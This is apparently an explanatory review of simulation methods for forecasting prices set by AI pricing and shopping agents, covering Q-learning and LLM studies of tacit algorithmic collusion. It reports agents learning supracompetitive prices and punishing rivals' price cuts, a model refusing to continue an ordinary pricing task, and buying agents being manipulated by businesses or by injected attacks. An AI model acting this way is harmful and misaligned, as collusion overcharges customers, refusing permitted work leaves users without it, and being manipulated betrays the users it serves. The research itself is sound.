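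Sanity checks test whether the agents can do the basic task. For pricing, the simplest check is to remove the rival. With one seller, the best price in the usual logit market is 1.802. Fish and colleagues gave this task to five models in the winter of 2023–24, with three runs each. Only GPT-4 reached the best price, and it did so in every run. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its runs, and Llama 2 couldn't follow the required answer format. A model that fails this test might charge a high price against a rival only because it can't find a better one. But real shops may use agents that would fail, so a forecast based only on models that pass applies only to competent agents.

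The forecaster can also check whether agents respond to their incentives. Zhu and Chang told a seller's agent to press harder for profit, and its average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. They tested only three buyer profiles with two conversations each, so this doesn't show that such instructions generally lower profit, but it does mean they couldn't assume their "self-interested" seller was maximising profit. In bargaining simulations, the forecaster can include cases where no deal should happen. Bergemann and colleagues set the seller's cost above the buyer's value for 200 of their 600 items, so any agreement on those items is a mistake by at least one agent.

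Simulations of buying agents need to test whether list order affects the agents' choices. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between hotels and presented each choice in both orders. Five models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. A simulation that always listed the cheapest hotel first would have made these models look highly sensitive to price.

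### Counting runs

Suppose a forecaster runs the two-seller market 20 times and records one seller's price in the last 50 periods of each run. That gives 1,000 prices but only 20 independent observations, because agents react to earlier prices and a run that settles at a high price tends to stay there. If the run averages have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of the overall average is 0.20/√20, or 0.045. Treating all 1,000 prices as independent would give 0.006 and make the forecast look seven times as precise as it is. The two sellers in a run aren't independent either, so Fish and colleagues use only one of them when they test whether two prompts lead to different prices.

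Ruling out rare events takes more runs. If none of 21 runs ends in a price war, the true rate could still be as high as 13% at 95% confidence. Repeating runs also guards against selecting lucky results. Zhu and Chang picked the four buyer profiles that had gained the most from the platform rules in a single conversation, with an average gain of 229. When they repeated each case three times, the average fell to 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Differences between repeats of the same case accounted for half the variation, even though the models ran at a low temperature.

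No customer paid the $90 average price in the grinder example, because the runs fell into two groups. In *Market-Bench*, a few agents steadily built up capital while most struggled to break even, so the average agent was typical of neither group. Averaging prices across groups also distorts the collusion index. If half the runs of the two-seller logit game end at the competitive price and half at the joint-monopoly price, the average price is 1.699. Two sellers that both charged 1.699 would have a collusion index of 0.71, but the average index across the runs is 0.50. The forecaster should calculate the index for each run, plot the results and report how many runs fall into each group.

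### Changing one condition at a time

To learn how a third shop affects prices, the forecaster should add the shop and change nothing else. In software, it is easy to change something else by accident. In Zhu and Chang's first experiment, the two platform rules appeared to raise total gains by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units for small, medium and large versions of the same model. But the agents under the rules also used a different offer format, which let the buyer decline extras one by one. When every agent used the same format, the effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8 units.

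Changing only one condition at a time can miss the effects of combinations, though. With the largest model, each rule alone slightly reduced total gains, by 3.5 and 8.4 units, while the two together raised them by 23.8. That result comes from one conversation per case and may be noise, but a forecaster who expects two changes to happen together should also simulate them together.

Prompt wording needs the same care as the market rules. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told agents to be strategic and maximise their payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They wrote this instruction either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list, and ran each version 30 times. The format changed the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek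 V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed past moves had little effect. *Bias Cascade* (2026) finds that how well a simulation reproduces known experimental effects depends on the model and the wording, but not on the number of simulated participants.

A forecaster who doesn't know the rival shop's prompt should therefore sample several plausible wordings. If the average price varies between wordings with standard deviation σ_w, and between runs of one wording with standard deviation σ_r, then W wordings with R runs each give an overall average with variance

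σ_w²/W + σ_r²/(WR).

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 both between prompt wordings and between runs of the same wording, and the budget allows 60 runs. Sixty runs of one wording give a standard error of 0.10, while six runs of each of ten wordings give 0.034, because extra runs of one wording can't remove the uncertainty about the others. If the forecaster knows the exact prompts, variation between wordings no longer adds to the error. The same reasoning applies when the model version is unknown.

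Such designs soon become expensive. Two agents that set prices for 300 periods make 600 calls to a language model, so testing every combination of five wordings, three models and two market conditions, with 30 runs per combination, takes 540,000 calls. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) recommends borrowing screening methods from older simulation research. With these methods, the forecaster first varies many design choices in a few runs each, then spends most of the budget on the choices that affect the results.

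### Resetting and replaying a run

A researcher can restore a simulated market and each software agent's notes as they stood in, say, week 40, change one thing and let the run continue. The researcher can't do this with human traders, who would remember what came next. Two branches of the same run share an identical history up to the split, as *SocioVerse2* (2026) notes, so earlier events can't explain why they differ afterwards.

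Chance can still make runs differ, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accounts for this with a placebo. It replaces one action and continues the run five times, then restores the same point, keeps the original action and continues five more times. The difference between the two sets of runs estimates the effect of the replacement.

Researchers can use replay to change an agent's notes or to replace the agent itself. Fish and colleagues reset 42 runs to early periods, erased one agent's insights file and replaced its plans with a single sentence. The agent charged more when the sentence was about avoiding price wars than when it was about undercutting. Erasing the file might also have affected prices, but it was erased in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. *BazaarBench* (2026), which simulates a second-hand market with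 100 agents, switches 20 of them to a different model from a saved state and keeps the other 80 the same. The consumer group could use this method to see what would happen if one shop upgraded its agent.

Replay works only if the saved state is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. Comparing only the copies would have missed the error, so researchers need to check that an unedited replay matches the original run. Exact replay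 may be impossible with commercial models, in which case the forecaster has to compare repeated continuations instead.

Replay is also better evidence of what caused an agent's action than the agent's own explanation. An agent may write that it is keeping its price high to avoid a price war, but the same prompt could have produced both the sentence and the price. Fish and colleagues warn against taking such explanations at face value, which is why they tested the sentences by inserting them. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a similar test, where the researcher replaces one step of the agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from there. If the answer stays the same, that step probably didn't cause it.

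Reading the whole conversation doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and Chang's seller asked about five times as many probing questions under the stronger profit instruction, so a reader would have thought it the tougher bargainer, but it earned less. Counting patterns across many transcripts can mislead too. In a set of agent-safety tests that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through replies from outside services, but 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share doesn't indicate a particular weakness.

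### Magentic Marketplace as a worked case

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) followed most of these steps in a much larger market. The simulation, built mainly at Microsoft, has 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Customers want meals from Mexican restaurants or, in a second version, work from building contractors. The researchers asked how much customers gain when their agents have to find a suitable business and ask it for details.

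A customer's agent first searches for businesses and receives their names and descriptions. It then sends them messages to ask about menus, prices and features such as outdoor seating. A business's agent can reply with a message or with a formal proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it. Because proposals are separate from messages, a program can distinguish offers from conversation, as in the bargaining design of Bergemann and colleagues.

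Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features. The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, with outdoor seating, so V is $22. Buying it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gives a gain of $12. Buying it for $10 at a restaurant without outdoor seating gives a loss of $10. Adding up the gains and losses from all purchases gives consumer welfare. This measure treats a near miss as a complete waste of money, so it probably exaggerates the harm from small mistakes.

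For benchmarks, the researchers calculated the results of simple rules, such as choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignoring the other features. The best possible result was about $2,200, which would require every customer to buy from the cheapest suitable restaurant. The researchers ran each condition five times with models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

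Results depended heavily on search quality. When the platform gave each agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. When agents had to write their own queries and page through the results, they did worse, although the leading commercial models still beat the cheapest-restaurant rule. Agents had to ask questions and choose a proposal in both conditions, so the difference came from finding suitable businesses.

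The researchers then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. The table gives approximate welfare in the restaurant market, taken from Microsoft's own summary of the work, *Magentic Marketplace*.

| Model | 3 search results | 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | $1,800 | $600 |
| **GPT-5** | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | $1,700 | $1,350 |
| **GPT-4.1** | $1,850 | $1,700 |
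| **GPT-4o** | $1,550 | $1,450 |

A standard model would not have predicted these losses, because a rational buyer can ignore extra options that aren't worth examining. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. But too little searching can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini contacted more than a hundred and its customers still lost out. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the same model might not show this loss at a higher reasoning setting.

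Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists did more damage because agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. In a separate test, models that completed purchases chose the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. GPT-4o always chose the first in the restaurant market. A model in which buyers compare every proposal would predict that the best offer wins regardless of when it arrives. A forecaster could add a preference for early proposals to an equilibrium model, but would first need a reason to suspect that agents have that preference.

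It is clearer that this bias exists than how large it is. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal only 4.5 times as often as the third. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 choices. And if all three proposals are equally good, the customer loses nothing by accepting the first. A better test would make the later proposals cheaper and measure how large the discount must be before the agent waits. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) uses this approach for marketing claims, measuring how much more a seller can charge when its listing includes one. Bansal and colleagues could also rerun the market with a rule that holds back all proposals until three have arrived. If longer lists then did less harm, that would support their explanation.

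They also tested whether businesses could manipulate the agents, and found that some models resisted almost every attempt while others were easy to exploit.

The platform's creators recommended it again in *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) for testing how market design affects welfare, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the proposal test on 2026 models. The closest later evidence is Kireyev's hotel study, which included newer models such as GPT-5.4, which weighed price and quality instead of always taking the first-listed hotel. That doesn't show that the newer models have overcome the bias towards early proposals, because choosing from a complete list is a different task from deciding whether to wait for another proposal. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results, yet they still favoured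 the first proposal to arrive.

The businesses in the simulation didn't learn from earlier sales, so they never discovered that a quick reply wins orders. Real businesses would have a strong reason to respond faster, and perhaps less reason to cut prices. Forecasting how much faster they would respond would require letting the businesses choose their response times and solving the resulting game for its equilibrium.

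## Testing the pricing forecast on learning algorithms

The businesses in Magentic Marketplace never learned from their sales, but the longest-running tests of the pricing forecast use algorithms that do little else. These algorithms rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour the ones that have earned high rewards. Such a program has no prompt and is not trained on economics texts, so if two of them arrive at a supracompetitive price, neither instructions nor textbooks can explain it.

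### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning what the algorithm observes before it acts, and a column for each action. For a grinder shop that remembers one week, the state is last week's pair of prices and the action is this week's price. With two possible prices, the table has four rows and two columns. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards.

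Each week the algorithm finds the row for the current state and usually charges the price with the highest value. With probability ε it explores instead, which means picking a price at random. It then observes its profit π and the new state s′, and revises the entry for the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

The last term is the highest value in the new state's row, δ is the discount factor, and the learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets. Every other entry stays the same.

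Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Both shops charged $100 last week, and in the row for those prices, shop A's table has $58,000 for charging $100 again and $56,000 for cutting to $80. Shop A explores by charging $80 while shop B stays at $100, so A earns $4,000, the most it can make in a week. But the best value in A's next row is only $50,000, because B has usually answered a price cut with one of its own. The bracket comes to 4,000 + 0.95 × 50,000 = $51,500, and the revised entry is 0.85 × 56,000 + 0.15 × 51,500 = $55,325. The estimated value of cutting the price falls despite the profitable week, because A's table can reflect B's punishment without containing a model of B.

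A single Q-learning algorithm in a stable environment eventually finds the best actions under fairly mild conditions. This is not guaranteed when two sellers learn at the same time, because each one's best price changes as the other learns. Researchers therefore have to run the algorithms to see which prices they end up charging.

### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning algorithms into the logit pricing game, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.925. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and based its choice on both algorithms' prices in the previous period, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Exploration, the share of prices chosen at random, started at 100% and faded towards zero. Training ended when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, which took about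 850,000 periods on average at mid-range settings. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed at which exploration faded, with 1,000 sessions of each.

The average collusion index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations, and was 0.85 in the one studied most closely, so the one-shot forecast was clearly wrong. The results were consistent with the repeated-game forecast, but only because that forecast allows almost any price.

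Theory was more accurate about the direction of change as sellers were added. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. If all the sellers in a market charged one steady price, the index values would correspond to prices of about 1.77 with two sellers, 1.66 with three and 1.63 with four. Customers would pay less as sellers were added, even though the joint-monopoly price rises. The index may have fallen partly because learning became harder, since a third seller increases the table to around 50,000 entries. With more exploration to compensate, the three-seller index was close to 0.75.

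Less patient algorithms also colluded less. At a discount factor of 0.35, the index was 0.16, which is close to competitive because rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would already give 0.12. But grim trigger can still sustain a price of 1.80 at that discount factor, which yields about 90% of the extra profit, so the algorithms stopped colluding well before collusion became unsustainable in equilibrium. As the discount factor fell further, the index rose slightly, contrary to the theory. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower discount factor also makes the table change faster, which disrupts learning.

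To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until training had finished and forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. Both algorithms then followed their tables again. From a shared price of 1.78, the rival typically dropped its price to about 1.54, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of sessions, the algorithm forced to cut its price ended up worse off for it. After a small forced cut, both algorithms went below the cut price before recovering. The researchers thought this would be unlikely in a system drifting back to its resting point. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, and that this was tacit collusion.

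Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, found similar behaviour when two sellers of identical products took turns changing prices. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of those reached the maximum joint profit. In those 241 runs, forcing one seller to cut its price set off a downward price spiral that cost that seller money, and prices then jumped back.

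With 25 possible prices, the runs almost never reached an equilibrium. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the cycle began again. The same seller always made this costly jump, and the other earned more. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, so a forecast of the average could be accurate but of little use to customers for predicting the price in a given week.

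### High prices without punishment

*Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper on Q-learning firms, defines the terms economists now use to debate these results. Collusion is genuine if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high price, and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

One possible cause of failure is too little exploration. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that imperfect exploration could explain why algorithms they trained to operate batteries quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. If a price cut does badly in a few early trials, the algorithm gives it a low value. Once exploration has faded, the algorithm never tries the cut again, so it never corrects that value.

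Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the logit game to two prices, 1.473 and 1.925, so they could identify every possible strategy. In 41% of 1,000 simulations, both sellers learned to charge the high price after a period in which their prices matched and the low price after one in which they differed. This is an equilibrium in which sellers punish a deviation with the low price. In another 2.4% they learned grim trigger, and in 3.6% they always charged the competitive price. In the other 53% they settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so equilibrium punishment can't account for all of the high pricing.

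They also built a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being collusive. Both sellers charge the low price only in the period after seller A alone charged it. If a researcher forces A to cut, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, and A loses money overall. But A never responds to a cut by seller B, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 a period instead of 0.338. A researcher who forced only A to cut would see what looks like punishment and miss this.

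Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza describe a mechanism, which they call spontaneous coupling, that doesn't require memory of past prices. Each seller's profit depends on both prices, so when one seller changes its price, the other's profit estimates change and it may soon change its price too. Suppose the two grinder shops start changing prices in the same weeks. Each then earns $3,000 when it charges $100 and $2,400 when it charges $80, and concludes that $100 is better. It rarely cuts its price alone, which would earn it $4,000. The two shops' estimation errors are linked, and they keep the price high even though neither shop threatens the other.

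John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied how the update rule affects prices. The standard formula revises only the value of the price the shop charged. A shop that knew its demand could also work out what $80 would have earned against the rival's actual price and revise that value too. With algorithms that count only current-period profit, this change lowered prices to the competitive level. It should also remove the linked errors, because the shop now compares $80 and $100 against the same rival price.

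Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the algorithms in that study explored mechanically instead of at random. A designer can produce mechanical exploration by setting every initial value too high, so that the value of each price falls when the algorithm tries it and another price then looks better. They argue that algorithms that explore at random learn genuine collusion even when they revise one entry at a time. Their original experiment offers some support, because algorithms without memory, which can't punish, earned little more than the competitive profit. If the high prices had come only from failing to find profitable price cuts, taking away memory should not have lowered them so much.

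### An audit of the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same game and then stopped all learning. The algorithms' prices were 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. This corresponds to about 0.87 on the profit-based collusion index, which reproduces the original result. They also reproduced the forced-cut result, since the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

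They then forced one algorithm to raise its price. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its own price, much as it had when the first algorithm cut. This alone doesn't rule out collusion, since a strategy may punish any departure from the agreed price. But in 914 pairs, play returned to the same price or price cycle from every starting point. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the algorithms had learned to resume cooperation. The newer paper points out that such a pair would recover from any disturbance, so recovery is poor evidence of a rule for deterring cheating.

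The most damaging test dropped the assumption that a cheater cuts its price once and then goes back to its old strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best complete plan against each algorithm's fixed table. On average, that plan earned 17.5% more than the algorithm was earning. Both algorithms were already playing a best response in only one pair. When the rival was scripted to play grim trigger, 77% of agents undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation.

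This conflicts with the original study, in which both algorithms played a best response in about half the sessions and the average loss from suboptimal play was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one price change at a time. Training length also explains part of the gap. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%. Running the newer calculation on the original tables could settle the disagreement. The evidence so far suggests that the algorithms deter a brief price cut but often fail to deter a well-planned series of cuts.

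### Training time and new rivals

Even genuine collusion would matter little if firms never reached it. At one price a week, 850,000 periods of learning would take more than 16,000 years, and at one price a minute, about 19 months. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that with a discount factor of 0.95, profit earned after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1% of a firm's discounted total. During the first 165 periods, the algorithms choose prices almost entirely at random. They earn more than the competitive profit only because most of the 15 available prices lie above the competitive price. If the prices were spread evenly around it, random choice would earn 22% less than the competitive profit.

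Firms could train their algorithms in a simulator first, but the rival in the simulator may differ from the one in the market. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained algorithms with new partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, though that still meant tens of thousands of periods at real prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched their algorithms with learning switched off, and prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, or about 0.22 on the profit index. Q-learners also stayed fairly close to the competitive price when Keppo and colleagues paired them with LLM agents.

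The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that, to collude, two firms would have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which suggests an explicit cartel agreement. That is a good reason not to expect Q-learning cartels among ordinary shops. The argument is weaker where many sellers rent the same pricing product, because their settings could match without an agreement.

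### What would bring the price down

Suppose a forecaster predicts a price of 1.77 and the market settles there. A regulator who wants to lower the price needs to know why it is high, and can't learn that from the price alone.

| Change to the market | If punishment sustains the price | If the sellers have missed a profitable cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers can no longer see rivals' past prices** | Price should fall | Price may stay high |
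| **Sellers care less about future profit** | Price should fall | Little direct effect |
| **One seller installs a better optimiser** | Price may stay high | Price should fall |
| **Algorithms also learn from prices they didn't charge** | Price may stay high | Price should fall |

The forecaster could therefore be right about the price level but recommend a remedy that does nothing. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the ones that only seem to collude, so technical progress might reduce the problem in some markets. An equilibrium forecaster would expect progress to make the problem worse if better algorithms were also better at punishing price cuts.

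Changing which sellers compete with each other should help in either case, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues let an extra seller enter and leave at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, the index dropped below 0.60 and price cuts became profitable in a sizeable share of sessions. But the rematching results show that the old sellers can learn to keep prices high again, so a regulator would need to know how quickly that happens.

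### Theories based on learning

The folk theorem identifies which outcomes patient players could sustain if they could carry out any strategy, but not when those outcomes would emerge. Newer theories start from the learning rule and work out where it leads. Den Boer and colleagues did this for the two-price game. While a rival explores often, its prices are too random for rewards and punishments to work. They calculated that grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the exploration rate falls below 0.515, and the strategy based on matching prices only below 0.292. Under their exploration schedule, the rate crossed these thresholds at periods 6,633 and 12,308. In the simulations, each kind of collusion began to spread at about the predicted time.

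Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, lets the firms choose how much their Q-learning algorithms explore. The algorithms then play a game such as price competition or an auction, and each firm collects its long-run average payoff. In every equilibrium of this choice, both firms earn strictly more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. This forecast is more specific than the folk theorem's, which always allows the competitive outcome. In simulations, the firms tended to choose more exploration than would have been best for them jointly. The model counts only long-run payoffs, so it ignores the long and costly training period.

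Learning theories can also explain why details that seem economically trivial matter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reasoned that a finer set of prices should weaken coordination because it spreads the same amount of exploration over more states. When they increased the number of prices from 15 to 100 over the same range, the average price fell from 64% to 24% of the way to the monopoly level. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect such a drop, because letting sellers choose 1.77 as well as 1.78 hardly changes the set of sustainable outcomes. The size of the effect depends on training, though. Calvano and colleagues still found a collusion index of 0.70 with 100 prices.

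All of these predictions require the forecaster to know the agents' learning rule, as does Nisan and Zerah's result that domination-avoiding agents end up near the competitive price. Changing the rule can reverse the forecast even if demand, costs and patience stay the same.

Slow learning matters less in financial markets, where algorithms can trade millions of times in days or hours. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading algorithms that have private information about an asset and learn by reinforcement how aggressively to trade on it. If they all trade aggressively, the price soon reflects this information and their profits shrink. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

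They did so in two ways. In one, the traders watch the market price and trade aggressively for a time if it moves in a way that suggests a rival has stopped cooperating. This works only when there is little random trading by others, because otherwise the traders can infer too little from the price about what a rival has done. In the other, the algorithms share a learning bias that leads them to undervalue aggressive trading, and this continues even when the market is noisy. The theory of imperfect monitoring correctly predicts that noise undermines punishment, but a forecaster who relied on it alone would wrongly expect noisy markets to be competitive.

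## Testing the pricing forecast on language models

A Q-learning algorithm starts with no knowledge of markets and needs hundreds of thousands of periods to reach a high price. An LLM agent has already learned from text that includes accounts of how firms compete, so it can choose a plausible price in its first week. Researchers can therefore test the pricing forecast over a few hundred periods, about as long as a real shop might keep the same agent.

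### The wording of the prompt

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into the two-seller logit game, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.925. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and the prompt didn't tell them that the rival was a computer program. The researchers collected the main data in December 2023 and January 2024, so the results are for a model that is now several generations old.

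The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times for 300 periods. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The profit prompt repeated that goal and warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The volume prompt encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the volume prompt, they averaged 1.689 over the last 50 periods, 15% above that level. The profit prompt led to significantly higher prices, in some runs above 1.925, and to total profits close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked agents with the profit prompt whether undercutting sells more, they consistently answered yes, so the volume prompt's remark about lower prices didn't give the agents new information. The wording seems to have changed what they focused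 on.

Other models also respond to wording, but at different price levels. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 76% of runs with the profit prompt ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the volume prompt. In the runs with unscaled prices, the average was 1.730 with the profit prompt and 1.398, which is below the competitive level, with the volume prompt. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, report different outcomes for English and Portuguese prompts in another two-seller market. A forecaster who knows only that an agent was told to maximise profit can't be sure whether its price will be above or below the competitive level.

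### Whether a fear of price wars keeps prices high

GPT-4 agents with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues used the replay experiment described earlier to test whether such text affected prices. They inserted three sentences about avoiding price wars, one at a time, into all 42 runs, for both agents, at each of periods 2 to 13. That gave 3,024 new prices (3 × 42 × 2 × 12) to compare with the originals.

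The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, between 4% and 5% of the monopoly markup of 0.925. The increase was 0.058 in runs with the volume prompt but 0.020 with the profit prompt, perhaps because agents given the profit prompt were already cautious. Four sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The worry about price wars therefore raises prices, although one sentence accounts for only a small part of the gap between 1.473 and 1.689.

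It is less clear that the rival would really have started a price war. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous period. With the profit prompt, the coefficient was 0.484 on the agent's own last price and 0.103 on the rival's. If the rival cuts its price by 0.10 and keeps it there, the agent lowers its own by about 0.01 at first and eventually by a total of about 0.02 (0.10 × 0.103/(1 − 0.484)).

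Such a weak response would not deter cheating. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925, and one cuts to 1.662 and stays there. It earns 0.41 in the first period and 0.39 after the rival has fully responded, compared with 0.34 without the cut. The estimate mostly reflects small price changes, so a large cut might provoke a harsher response. If it doesn't, a lasting cut would be profitable, and the agents are avoiding a price war that wouldn't happen. The collusion would then be at least partly spurious, in the sense used for Q-learning.

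### Newer models and patient prompts

In a version posted in March 2026, Fish and colleagues report 21 runs with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model from December 2025, all using the profit prompt and a high reasoning setting. The price averaged 1.79, still above the competitive price after two years of progress in language models.

Prices varied widely around the average, however. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned 0.325 a period, for a collusion index of 0.89. They earned 0.272 on average, for an index of 0.43. Profit can be that low only if prices differed widely between runs, periods or sellers. The median profit was higher, at 0.292, which suggests that a minority of runs did badly. A forecast of 1.79 would match the average price but describe individual markets poorly.

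The one-shot equilibrium forecast was lower than the prices GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 set. The repeated-game forecast allows all of these prices, but it also allows the one-shot price of 1.473. Theory did better at predicting which seller would charge more and which would earn more. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller a better product, it charged more and earned more, as the logit model predicts. When one agent had the profit prompt and the other had the volume prompt, the agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less. That also fits the model, because the other agent's price was closer to its own best response.

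When the researchers changed the volume prompt to state that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. This result is consistent with the theory, because a seller with a discount factor of 0.998 also prefers its profit sooner but is patient enough to collude. Testing the effect of patience requires a prompt that specifies how much future profit is worth today.

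### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues stated the discount factor in the prompt as either 0.95 or 0. They also derived their predictions before running the agents, which makes their study the most direct test of a comparative static. Their model predicts that collusion will weaken if one seller is impatient or can't see its rival's past prices.

They ran each condition ten times with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. They then ran the same conditions five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The collusion indices in the table are approximate because they are calculated as if both sellers charged the average price.

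| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1: price | DeepSeek-R1: index | GPT-5-mini: price | GPT-5-mini: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| **One patient, one impatient** | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| **One can't see the rival's prices** | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| **Both impatient** | 1.47 | 0.00 | 1.05 | −1.75 |

Both predictions held with DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when their patience was unequal and to 7% when their data was unequal. Two impatient sellers charged 1.472, almost exactly the equilibrium forecast of 1.473.

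Keppo and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern, but this holds only for price, which fell with either kind of inequality. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged so much more than the monopoly price of 1.925 that they earned little more than competitive profits. Making one of them impatient brought the price down close to the monopoly level and made the pair far more profitable. The prediction correctly forecast that customers would pay less, but it was wrong about how much of the monopoly profit the sellers would capture. The impatient GPT-5-mini sellers also charged 29% less than the competitive price of 1.473, at which they could have earned about ten times as much.

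The DeepSeek runs help explain the prices between the extremes. In a typical run with unequal patience, the patient seller charged 1.653 and the impatient one 1.602. The impatient seller's best response would have been about 1.55, but charging 1.602 reduced its profit by only about 1%. Its price was close to what the logit game predicts for an impatient seller whose rival charges a high price.

With unequal data, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices typically charged 1.60 and rarely moved. The informed seller tested lower prices, found that its rival didn't react, and settled at 1.55, close to its best response of 1.53. Here the formula with the detection probability ρ correctly predicts which seller will undercut and how the profits are divided. At those prices, the informed seller earns 0.277 a period and the other 0.248.

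However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unequal data from the effect of less data, because Keppo and colleagues didn't test two sellers that both lacked their rival's prices. If that pair also charged about 1.58, the lack of information would explain the weaker collusion, and a rule that made sellers' data unequal would work no better than one that restricted it for everyone.

Average prices for two patient DeepSeek sellers varied very little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.027. Nothing in a repeated game with many equilibria would lead ten separate markets to settle on nearly the same price, so the consistency probably comes from the shared model and prompt. The stopping rule may also have hidden some variation. Lee decided against stopping runs early because a pilot showed that early stopping would have missed late changes in some markets, and more often for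 some models than others.

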